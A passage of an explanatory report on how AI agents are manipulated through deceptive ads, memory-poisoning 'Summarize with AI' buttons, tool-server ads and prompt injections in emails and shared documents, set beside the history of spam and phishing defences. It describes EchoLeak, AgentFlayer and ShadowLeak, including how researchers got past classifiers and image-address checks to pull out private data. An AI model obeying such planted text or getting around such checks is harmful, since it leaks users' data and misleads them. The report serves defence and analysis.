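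Newer commercial models may be harder to mislead. In the test by Chen, Ren and colleagues, planted recommendations succeeded at most 31.4% of the time against any model. The rates of 70% to 90% in *SafeGEO* are therefore not typical of all agents, but the two tests used different questions and pages, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress between models. Wen and colleagues also tested only single requests answered from text. An agent that asks follow-up questions or examines product photos could do better or worse.

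Only one seller cheated at a time in these experiments. If several competitors made the same false claim, each would probably gain less, but the user could end up with a worse set of choices. The comparison between defenses is likely to apply to real shops better than the percentages do, because a false product claim contains no command to filter out there either. Measuring the actual rates would require a shop's cooperation and a way to stop test purchases before customers paid for the wrong product.

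## Advertisements and "Summarize with AI" buttons

It may be a long time before an agent reads a fake review. An advertiser can reach agents sooner by paying for space on a page that already has visitors. Some companies use a free method, putting a button on their own site that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in.

### How an ad reaches a page

A site that carries ads usually leaves a slot in the page for an advertising company to fill. When someone opens the page, the company runs an automatic auction among advertisers, and the winner's ad loads in the slot. The advertiser pays for each view or click. The site's owner rarely sees the ad beforehand and relies on the advertising company to check advertisers' identities and review their ads.

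Resale weakens those checks. A network that wins a slot can auction it again to other networks. *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) found slots that went through up to 15 auctions before showing a harmless ad, and up to 30 before a malicious one. So a site owner who chooses a reputable network can't be sure who will supply the ad.

In the earlier model of an attacker's return, buying an ad replaces the chance of selection with a price per view. eWEEK reported on a malicious campaign that used more than 100 fake advertising domains and paid 19 cents per 1,000 views. At that price, $100 buys about 526,000 views, though most would come from people. If one view in 1,000 came from an AI agent (an invented figure), the attacker would pay 19 cents for each agent view.

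### Malicious ads before AI agents

Zarras and colleagues loaded pages from more than 40,000 sites every day for three months and collected 673,596 different ads. About 1% were malicious. Most of these came from domains on more than five security blacklists, while others redirected visitors or offered them malware. The sample included sites where an antivirus company had previously found malicious behavior, so the rate may be lower in ordinary browsing.

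Ads on popular sites were no safer. The 10,000 most popular sites showed 77% of all the ads and 82% of the malicious ones. Instructions planted in web pages, by contrast, are rarest on popular sites. Advertising could therefore let attackers place text on well-known sites where they have no other way to do so.

Ad networks varied widely in how well they reviewed ads. At some, more than a third of the ads were malicious. Larger networks generally filtered better, but there were exceptions, including one that supplied almost 3% of all the ads and a significant share of the malicious ones. Zarras and colleagues suggested that networks share a blacklist, so that an attacker rejected by one couldn't move to another.

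Scammers may also plant text aimed at automated ad reviewers. Unit 42 found a scam page that did this, but knew of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer.

### Whether browsing agents notice ads

Many AI tools never receive the ads on a page. Ads usually load through scripts after the page opens, so a tool that downloads only the page's source gets an empty slot. Zarras and colleagues had to use a real browser to collect ads for this reason. Agents that operate a full browser do see ads, and several experiments have tested how these agents respond.

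In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a fictional hotel booking site with a banner ad and a sponsored listing. They gave each agent ten requests, mostly for romantic trips, and repeated each one ten times. They then replaced the text banner with an image with a clickable button on top.

| Agent's model | Text banner: banner clicks | Text banner: sponsored clicks | Image banner: banner clicks | Image banner: sponsored clicks |
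|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |

OpenAI's Operator, a ready-made browsing agent, clicked the text banner 47 times and the sponsored listing 20 times, and many of these clicks led to bookings. With the text banner, GPT-4o completed 84 bookings, 56 of them through the banner.

These numbers may overstate how persuasive the ads were. The banner offered a discounted romantic stay in Paris, which suited most of the requests, and the researchers had no ad-free version of the site for comparison. When the user asked for something cheap, the agents nearly always chose a cheaper hotel. But click counts can also understate an ad's influence. With the image banner, Claude picked the advertised hotel from the ordinary listings 24 times and still cited the banner's details as reasons.

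*Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) describes a later experiment on a copy of a news site. The agents never scrolled past the first two screens, and they clicked banners only when the banners had a button or label that software could read. But images can still influence newer agents. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which researchers raised a product's selection rate from 10% to 77% by changing only its image.

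*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested deceptive ads that used only what a real advertiser can supply, namely text, images and a link, and assumed no knowledge of the user's task. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o agents clicked the ad in 73% to 94% of runs, depending on the setup, and Claude 3.7 agents in 38% to 67%. Agents given written warnings based on knowledge of the attack still clicked about 50% of the time. The agents often recovered and finished the task at about the same rate as before, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack.

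The researchers inserted these ads with their own server, so no ad network reviewed them. A careful reviewer would have had good reason to reject them, since they misrepresented what a click would do. The researchers tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and counted clicks, not any harm that followed. The high click rates are a good reason to review ads with agents in mind, but they don't measure how often such an attack would succeed today.

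### Ads in the results of agents' tools

An ad can also reach an agent without a web page. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The operator of a shopping tool, for example, can include sponsored products in the tool's search results, which then enter the agent's context.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) examined 101,363 public tool servers. It found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%), and 226 returned ads in response to test queries. The ads varied with the topic of the query and whether the user seemed ready to buy.

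Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads the researchers collected had an explicit sponsored label, and 65% of the links hid their destination. When the researchers could tell who had inserted an ad, it was nearly always the server's operator. Such ads may never go through an ad network's review. EasyList, a list that many web ad blockers use, matched only 4.5% of the links.

Most of the ads that the researchers could trace to operators were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission on a sale. These links aren't attacks, and the study did not test whether they changed what agents recommended. The missing labels still matter because agents take labels into account, and an agent can't give less weight to an ad it doesn't recognize as one. In an experiment reported in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a "Sponsored" tag reduced the odds that a shopping agent would choose a product by 20%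 to 34%, depending on the test date and the instructions.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard field to each paid result that lists its label, advertiser and destination. The user's software could then display this information regardless of what the model wrote. Dishonest operators could leave the field blank, but software could catch some of them by checking their links for affiliate codes.

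### Ads that reached people first

Two cases reported in 2026 involved using ads to reach people who install agents. Kaspersky's *Malware disguised as AI agents* describes a campaign, discovered in early March, in which attackers bought search ads aimed at people looking for Claude Code. The ads led to a copy of the tool's documentation, where the installation command installed malware. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that security researchers used Instagram ads to promote a test add-on, and that it reached 26,000 agents.

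Both campaigns relied on a person trusting the ad. Neither is evidence that a browsing agent obeyed an ad, but an agent asked to find and install software could encounter the same sponsored links.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to promote themselves, a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The button is a link to an AI assistant, and the link's address contains a request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trustworthy source. When a visitor clicks, the assistant opens in the visitor's own account and runs the request.

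Many assistants have a memory feature that saves facts and preferences from one conversation and adds them to the context of later ones. If the assistant saves the company's claim, it may treat that claim as the user's own preference weeks later.

Unlike text planted in a web page, text delivered this way doesn't have to rank in a search or be kept when a page's text is extracted. The attacker only needs a click from someone who wants a summary. The text then appears where the user's own words normally do, so a model trained to distrust instructions in web pages may have no sign that a stranger wrote it.

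Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found just over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some of the prompts were meant to save whole passages of marketing copy.

Free tools made the practice easy to copy. CiteMET supplies ready-made code for the buttons. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* also names AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links without programming. A company can add the buttons in minutes with a website plugin and pays nothing per visitor.

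### Attempts and successes

Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It demonstrated the method on a fictional website, and an assistant saved that site as a preferred source. The report's example of an executive who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and changed over time, but it doesn't show that any saved entry changed a recommendation given to a real user.

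The count is also a poor measure of how common the buttons are, because a search of email traffic misses buttons that appear only on websites. Nor does a count of different prompts measure how many people clicked. There is good evidence that ordinary companies in many industries have tried the method, but much weaker evidence that they gained anything from it.

Microsoft said it had added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce several behaviors reported earlier. It listed filters for known injection patterns, separation of user instructions from outside content, continuous monitoring, and settings where users can view and delete saved memories. It didn't say which of these it introduced in response to the buttons. Filters and memory settings seem the most relevant, because the text from a button arrives as the user's own message and is therefore difficult to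 separate from the user's instructions.

### How long a planted memory lasts

Attackers can also reach an assistant's memory without a button. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint has described how an agent could save hidden text from a web page as a fact and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) attributes the danger to software supplying memories to the model as trusted context, so a planted entry can affect every request that recalls it until someone removes it.

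An entry that stays in memory may still have little effect, because the model sees it only if a retrieval step selects it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested planted text in memories that already held a long history of harmless conversations. The attacks still worked, but less well than in memories without that history, because the planted entries had to compete with more of the user's own entries for retrieval.

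Access to a user's history can also make promotion more persuasive. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller's text included instructions for an assistant based on GPT-5 to connect a product to the user's needs. The seller knew nothing about the user, but the assistant had access to the user's history. Users accepted the product more often than with neutral text, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points in three test environments. The users were AI models, so real shoppers may respond differently.

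### Paying for a view or waiting for a click

An ad costs money each time, and its influence normally ends when the advertiser stops paying. A button costs almost nothing and its effect can accumulate, so it can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people read an article with such a button, 2% click it, and the assistant saves the entry in a quarter of those cases. The company now has an entry in 50 people's assistants. If each person asks one relevant question a month and the entry changes 5% of the answers, the company gains about 30 recommendations a year.

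Defenders also have different ways to counter the two methods. An ad network can reject an ad before anyone sees it, or withdraw it everywhere at once. Nobody reviews a button on a company's own site, and the memory entries it creates are scattered across private accounts. However, the company that makes an assistant controls what a link may do, and could require the user to approve any memory that a prefilled request tries to save. This would protect even people who never check where a button leads.

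A button also has to name the company it promotes, so the company is easy to identify, whereas malicious advertisers can hide behind fake profiles. Companies with a reputation to protect therefore have a reason to stop once customers object.

### The case for calling it promotion

Sellers of the button tools market them as a "growth hack" for SEO that helps a site build a presence in AI memory. On this view, a button that asks an AI to remember a company is ordinary promotion, much like GEO, because the company is real, the visitor chooses to click, and the full request is visible in the link's address and usually in the chat.

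The visitor agreed to a summary without being told that the button could also affect the assistant's memory. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which installs itself on a person's computer without clear consent and keeps showing ads. An ordinary ad can make a brand name familiar to a person, but an assistant may treat a saved note as the user's instruction. Users who don't know the note is there can't discount it as they could an ad they remember seeing.

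Some people in marketing have made a similar comparison. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) likens prompt injection to the white-on-white text that websites once used to manipulate search rankings. The buttons would be easier to justify if their labels disclosed the whole request. A visitor who clicked "Summarize this page and remember us as a trusted source" would at least have agreed to both requests, though probably far fewer people would click.

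## How email spam and phishing were made more expensive

A spammer can send messages to millions of chosen people for almost nothing. Filters stop most of them, but sending is so cheap that a campaign can be profitable even with a success rate too low for other advertisers to make money.

### One sale per 12 million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet whose operators passed instructions to hijacked computers through a layer of intermediate machines. They ran eight of those machines themselves and changed the links in the outgoing spam, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy showed an error at checkout, so the study counted attempted purchases, not completed sales.

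| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% |

That is one attempted purchase per 12.4 million emails. Mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of the messages, and at the big providers, spam filters caught nearly all of those accepted. About one message in 14,600 reached the inbox in the researchers' Gmail test accounts, and none did in their Hotmail accounts.

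The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million emails. Paper advertising then cost at least $250 per thousand items, so at this response rate each sale would have cost more than $3 million in printing and postage.

Even email was too expensive for a spammer who had to buy delivery. Spam services reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages, and the spammer would probably have kept only about half of each sale as commission. To break even, the spammer would have needed delivery at one-twentieth of that price. The campaign made sense only for someone who already controlled a botnet and could send another million messages at almost no extra cost. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The researchers estimated that they had observed 1.5% of the botnet and that the whole campaign took in about $7,000 a day.

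These figures come from one campaign, and chance alone could have moved the count of 28 up or down by a third. The researchers strongly advised against applying their rates elsewhere. Another Storm campaign sent 83.7 million emails offering a fake electronic postcard, and 316 people ran the program from the linked site. That is one in 265,000 emails, about 47 times the pharmacy's rate.

Earlier defenses had helped create botnets like Storm. When mail servers began refusing messages from computers known to send spam, spammers switched to other people's computers. Blacklists came to include those computers too. Of the hijacked machines that reported back during the study, 81% appeared on one major blacklist, and newly listed ones typically appeared on it within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions. But Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm could add 3,500 to 8,500 new machines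 a day.

### Why payment was the scarce link

A spammer who sells goods also needs a website and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of this business hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, herbal products, replica luxury goods and software. For each seller, they identified the companies that registered its domain, hosted its site and processed its payments.

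The researchers obtained transaction details for 76 purchases, which went through 13 banks. Weighted by spam volume, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan accounted for over 60%.

Domain registration was concentrated too, with one Russian company registering almost 40% of the advertised domains, but sellers could replace a domain much faster than a merchant account. A new domain cost less than $1 in bulk, and about 900 accredited companies sold them. New hosting was also cheap and easy to find. A merchant account, which sellers needed to accept card payments, took days or weeks to open. Even middlemen who advertised quick accounts needed at least five days and held back part of the seller's money. Few banks would knowingly take on such customers. The team kept ordering for four months, during which most sellers kept their bank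 or moved to another in the same small group, and only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues could not place an order at every site, so the 95% figure relies on their assumption that all the shops in one sales program used the same bank. Their test orders supported this, with two exceptions.

Researchers proposed that American banks that issue credit cards refuse certain payments to the banks serving spammers. Investigators could use test purchases to update the list of those banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. The researchers did not test the proposal, which would have needed political support and cooperation from the card issuers.

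Blocking card payments also works only against people who sell something. A phisher poses as a trusted sender to get a password or to make the recipient open a malicious file, and doesn't need a merchant account to do so. Someone who emails an AI assistant hoping it will send back private documents doesn't need one either.

### What sender authentication proves

The original design of email lets the sender's software write any address in the "From" line, and phishing exploits this. Three standards now let the receiving mail server check that address using records that the domain's owner publishes in the domain name system (DNS), a public directory.

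With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner lists the servers that may send mail for the domain, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver verifies with a key the owner published. The signature also reveals whether anyone altered the signed parts of the message in transit.

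A message can pass SPF and DKIM even if the address the reader sees is forged, because SPF normally tests a separate return address and a DKIM signature can name a different domain from the one in the "From" line. A message passes DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy, asking receivers to reject messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or do nothing special.

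A pass shows that someone with control over the domain, or over an account on it, authorized the message, but not whether that person is honest. A scammer who registers a domain that differs by one letter from that of a Lisbon hotel can publish all the necessary records for it, so their messages will pass every check. Messages from a hijacked mailbox at the real hotel will pass too.

Authentication still stops scammers from using the hotel's domain to benefit from its good name, provided the hotel publishes a strict policy and the receiving server enforces it. Mail services can also hold complaints against an authenticated domain with more confidence, since its owner can't blame forgers. The scammer's new domain is cheap, but it has no record of sending mail that people wanted. Honest newcomers have the same handicap, as new websites did under TrustRank.

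### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

For years, email authentication was largely voluntary. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) reported that many bulk senders had not set up their systems properly, which let attackers hide among them. Google and Yahoo therefore introduced new requirements in February 2024.

Google's rules for bulk senders apply to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail and publish a DMARC record, and their marketing messages need a one-click way to unsubscribe. According to the security center HKCERT, their spam rates must also stay below 0.3%. If all 5,000 messages reached inboxes, 15 complaints would reach that limit. Yahoo avoided setting a fixed volume threshold. According to the email company Mailgun, Yahoo product director Marcel Becker thinks any organization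 that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender.

In October 2024 Google reported that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer that year, and that 50% more bulk senders were following best security practices. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays these figures from Forbes and separately reports that 2.5 million domains newly adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Valimail sells authentication services.

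Unauthenticated mail can fall without any drop in spam, because spammers can add authentication records just as newsletters can. The figures don't show how much phishing declined, or how much of the change was due to these rules. Google had already begun requiring some form of authentication from every sender in 2022, and reported a 75% fall in unauthenticated messages after that.

The rules also leave room for attackers. An earlier version of Google's guidance, which set out the enforcement timetable, accepted a DMARC policy of "none", so a company can comply without asking anyone to reject forgeries of its address. Android Central's *Gmail could start rejecting suspicious emails even before they reach your inbox* notes that the rules do not cover mail to Google Workspace accounts, which businesses use. An attacker who needs to reach only a few people, with a phishing email or an unwanted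 calendar invitation, can also stay far below 5,000 messages a day.

Google phased in enforcement, with a faster timetable for new domains. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says the company stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with measures that include permanently rejecting messages that don't comply. Honest senders bear some of the burden. In a Mailgun survey, 36.9% of senders were not familiar with the new requirements.

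### A changed default and the attackers' response

Phishers who wanted to install malware often emailed Office documents containing macros, small programs that automate tasks in Word or Excel. Office displayed a warning, but the recipient could run the macro by clicking a button. Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer, quoted by Thurrott, said that people were unknowingly enabling malicious macros.

In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default. Users now see a warning that the macro has been blocked, with a button to learn more, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. Computer Weekly reports that people can still enable the macro, but only by clicking through more steps.

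Sophos points out that Microsoft already offered a setting to block these macros, but it was off by default and awkward for small businesses and home users to turn on. Changing the default protected people who would never have looked for the setting.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) compared the attachments in malicious email campaigns before and during the change. Container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, hold other files. Windows shortcut files open another file or program.

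| Attachment | Change from October 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Office documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container and shortcut files combined | Up nearly 175% |
| Shortcut files alone | Up 1,675% |

The last figure is hard to interpret because Proofpoint didn't give the number of campaigns it started from. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would fit. For one of the two kinds of macro, Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's actual counts, which fell from just under 70 campaigns in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022.

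Container files appealed to attackers because Microsoft's block depended on a label marking files from the internet. The container received the label, but the document inside it did not. Attackers could also avoid macros altogether by putting other kinds of malicious file in the container.

Many attackers moved away from macros before the block had reached every user. Microsoft announced restrictions on an older type of Excel macro in October 2021 and on the main type in February 2022, and it was still rolling out the second change that summer. The announcements probably encouraged attackers to prepare, although a few large criminal groups also have a big effect on these counts. The later evidence is stronger. Proofpoint saw hardly any macro campaigns in early 2023, and IBM found a 93% year-over-year drop in its own data for spam carrying documents with the main type of macro.

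No standard method replaced macros. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers turned to PDF files, web page attachments and Microsoft OneNote files, and changed them regularly. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) describes constant experimentation, with groups copying a new technique within weeks or months after it first appeared. This displacement made more work for attackers, who had to keep finding and testing new methods. Proofpoint observed that some of the more sophisticated groups had the time and resources to do so.

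Proofpoint and IBM sell security services, and they counted campaigns or emails, not infected computers. Their figures are good evidence that the block made one method unattractive to attackers, but they don't measure how much of the reduction in harm attackers reversed by using other files.

### Charging computing work for each email

Charging for every message would be a more direct way to raise the cost of spam. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested a version that needed no money. The sender's computer would spend some time solving a puzzle for each email, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. Someone who sent a few messages a day would barely notice, but a spammer would run out of computing time.

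Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spamming unprofitable. They first considered a spammer who bought computers and charged 0.1 cents per email, a past high that prices might reach again. The puzzle would have to limit each computer to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds.

But spammers could use other people's computers, whose owners would pay for the hardware and electricity. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million hijacked machines. To keep spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, and would need almost six hours to solve the puzzles for them. Spammers could also double their output by hijacking twice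 as many machines.

Many honest people also send far more mail than average. Laurie and Clayton examined one day's mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Allowing for slower computers, they found that daily limits would have stopped 0.62% to 1.56% of customers from sending their usual mail. Hourly limits would have inconvenienced 5% to 13%, because many people turn on their computers shortly before sending messages, while a hijacked machine can work on puzzles all day.

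The results are a calculation based on one provider's customers and a rough estimate of the number of hijacked machines. Exempting trusted senders would have reduced the burden, but Laurie and Clayton expected any such scheme to be complex and fragile. In *Proof of Work -> atmospheric carbon*, Levine (2009) recalled meeting Dwork at a conference a couple of years earlier, where she said she didn't think the idea worked either.

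## Email and shared documents

Spam filters and sender authentication protect people who read messages and click on links. Many employers now give staff an AI assistant that searches mail and files and can read messages the user never opens.

### How a stranger's email ends up beside private records

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs, has access to emails, Teams chats, OneDrive files and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Assistants of this kind usually choose the few items that go into the model's context by searching a prebuilt index. To build the index, software splits each email or file into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software turns the question into an embedding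 too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the model.

Suppose an employee just back from Lisbon asks what they still need to claim travel expenses, and the assistant retrieves the four best matches. The scores in the table are invented.

| Passage | Author | Similarity to the question | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules on expense claims | Finance department | 0.84 | Yes |
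| Email about claiming travel expenses | A stranger | 0.81 | Yes |
| Unfinished claim form with a bank account number | The employee | 0.77 | Yes |
| Invoice for the room | The hotel in Lisbon | 0.74 | Yes |
| Notes from the Lisbon sales meeting | A colleague | 0.58 | No |

The stranger's email ranks second because it is about expense claims. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage, so the email reaches the model together with the employee's bank details. Permission checks don't keep the email out, because they block files the employee isn't allowed to open, and the employee is allowed to read their own mail.

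The stranger needed only the employee's address. With a file service, sharing a document with the victim may be enough. An attacker doesn't know what the recipient will ask the agent, but employees tend to ask about the same things, such as expenses and leave. The attacker can also email every address at a company, and each mailbox is another chance for the email to match a question.

To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out. An assistant that can send email provides one, and an assistant that only displays images from the web may provide one too. To show an image, software requests its address from the server that hosts it, and the server's owner can read the whole address. An attacker who owns the server can therefore read any password the model has put into that address.

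### EchoLeak

An earlier flaw in Copilot let attackers steal data only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how instructions in a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into the link as invisible characters. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, did not require the victim to click anything. Anyone who could email an employee could attempt it. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the email might mention a common subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence. When the employee later asked Copilot about that subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it to collect private information and send it to the attacker's server.

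Aim's researchers got past several protections that Microsoft already had. A classifier looked for prompt injections, but it missed an email that seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI. The researchers also got past a filter that removed certain links and images from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that restricted where Copilot's pages could send requests.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four parts: an outsider's email, access to the organization's content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a route for sending data out. The attack needed all four, so Microsoft could have stopped this data theft by closing that route, even if the model still obeyed the email.

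Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before Aim published, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's one-sentence description of the flaw, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), doesn't explain what the company changed.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Under both ratings, the attacker needs no account and the user doesn't have to do anything. Microsoft's rating is higher mainly because Microsoft judged that the flaw could give access to resources beyond the vulnerable component.

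Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls this the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" here means that the attack worked on a commercial product, not that a criminal used it.

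### A shared document and ChatGPT's connectors

Two months later, at the Black Hat security conference, researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated a similar attack through a document. ChatGPT's connectors let it search a user's accounts with other services, such as Google Drive. The researchers' document looked like an official guide to company meeting policies. It also contained about 300 words of instructions in tiny white text, according to a WIRED article quoted in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025).

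Accounts differ on how the document reached the model. In The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, the attacker only has to share it with the victim, and an ordinary request to summarize a meeting can then trigger the instructions. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* demonstrates an attack in which the user uploads the file to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. The sharing route is more worrying because the victim doesn't have to choose the file. But people often upload documents written by others, and Zenity points out that a malicious employee could tamper with files that colleagues already trust.

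In the demonstration, ChatGPT searched the user's Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to online services. It then put the keys into the address of an image, which loaded automatically. OpenAI had anticipated this kind of leak and checked image addresses before loading them. The check blocked the researchers' first attempt, but they found a way past it.

This method could leak only small amounts of data, not entire documents, but a single leaked key can open an account that holds far more. OpenAI patched the specific flaw quickly after Zenity reported it. Zenity staged the theft, and neither description of it mentions a real victim.

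### Closing the way out

OpenAI later described a stricter check in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records the addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is very unlikely to have recorded an address that a model has just built from somebody's API key. If an address hasn't been recorded, ChatGPT tries another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

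In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, a setting that further restricts ChatGPT's outbound requests. This makes data theft harder, but a stranger's email can still mislead the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, quotes OpenAI's warning that planted text can still enter the context and make an answer less accurate.

A list of trusted websites would be simpler, but some trusted sites forward visitors to other sites, and some let outsiders collect data. In January 2026, Willison described a flaw of the second kind in the email assistant Superhuman. It allowed images from a Google domain, and a service on that domain could store any data in an image request. Superhuman fixed the flaw. OpenAI also argues that strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

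A company's own monitoring may miss data that an AI agent leaks. In the ShadowLeak attack, hidden text in an email instructed ChatGPT's deep research feature, which had access to the user's Gmail, to find private data and visit a web address containing it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and office computers might have shown no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

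### What the email contest measured

These demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often a typical attempt succeeds. LLMail-Inject, the hacking contest mentioned earlier, offers some evidence of that rate. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 621 participants in 224 teams, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). The teams made roughly 371,000 submissions, or about 1,650 per team.

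The organizers combined four scenarios, two models and five defensive setups into 40 levels. Entrants knew which defense they faced:

- Prompt Shields, a classifier that examines the incoming text.
- TaskTracker, which examines the model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from the user's task.
- A second language model that judges whether the text is an attack.
- Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.
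- All of these together.

In two scenarios the model always received the attacker's email. In the other two, a retriever had to select it first. This requirement stopped few submissions. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted about 9,000 that never reached the model, all of which must have come from the scenarios with a retriever. The retriever therefore selected about 95% of the emails sent to those scenarios if they drew half of all submissions, and about 90% if they drew a quarter.

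The winner, who worked alone, solved 36 of the 40 levels, which must include at least 16 of the 20 that required retrieval. Each defense covered eight levels, so the winner beat every defense, including the combination of all the defenses, in at least four levels.

Retrieval would be a bigger obstacle for a real attacker than for the entrants, who could revise an email until the retriever picked it while the simulated user's question stayed the same. A real attacker has to guess what the recipient will ask, and the recipient's mailbox may hold hundreds of genuine messages on the same subject.

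The contest's rates for emails that the detectors caught or missed, given earlier, imply that the model called the email tool for about 42,000 of the 362,000 retrieved emails. That is 12%, a rough estimate of how often the model obeyed an email it received. The detectors caught roughly five-sixths of these, which reduced the share to 2%. Only 0.8% of the retrieved emails both evaded the detectors and produced exactly the right message. The detectors' real contribution is uncertain because entrants who faced no detectors would have written different emails.

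Even the 0.8% can mislead, because it averages over many failed experiments. A real attacker can experiment in private and send only the version that works. The contest's winner similarly said that an attacker would first test on their own accounts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives an example of a polished attack, an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email worked in 50% of tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process.

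Suppose an attacker emails 5,000 employees, 4% of them ask the assistant a related question, and the retriever selects the email half the time. The assistant then reads the email in 100 mailboxes. Data would leak from about one of those mailboxes at the contest's average rate, but from 50 at a rate of 50%.

Microsoft began a second round in March 2025 with stronger defenses, including a blocklist based on successful first-round emails and paraphrases of them. The blocklist should work best against people who copy known attacks, as should a filter for the repetitive instructions found on web pages.

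### Phishing emails that also target the assistant

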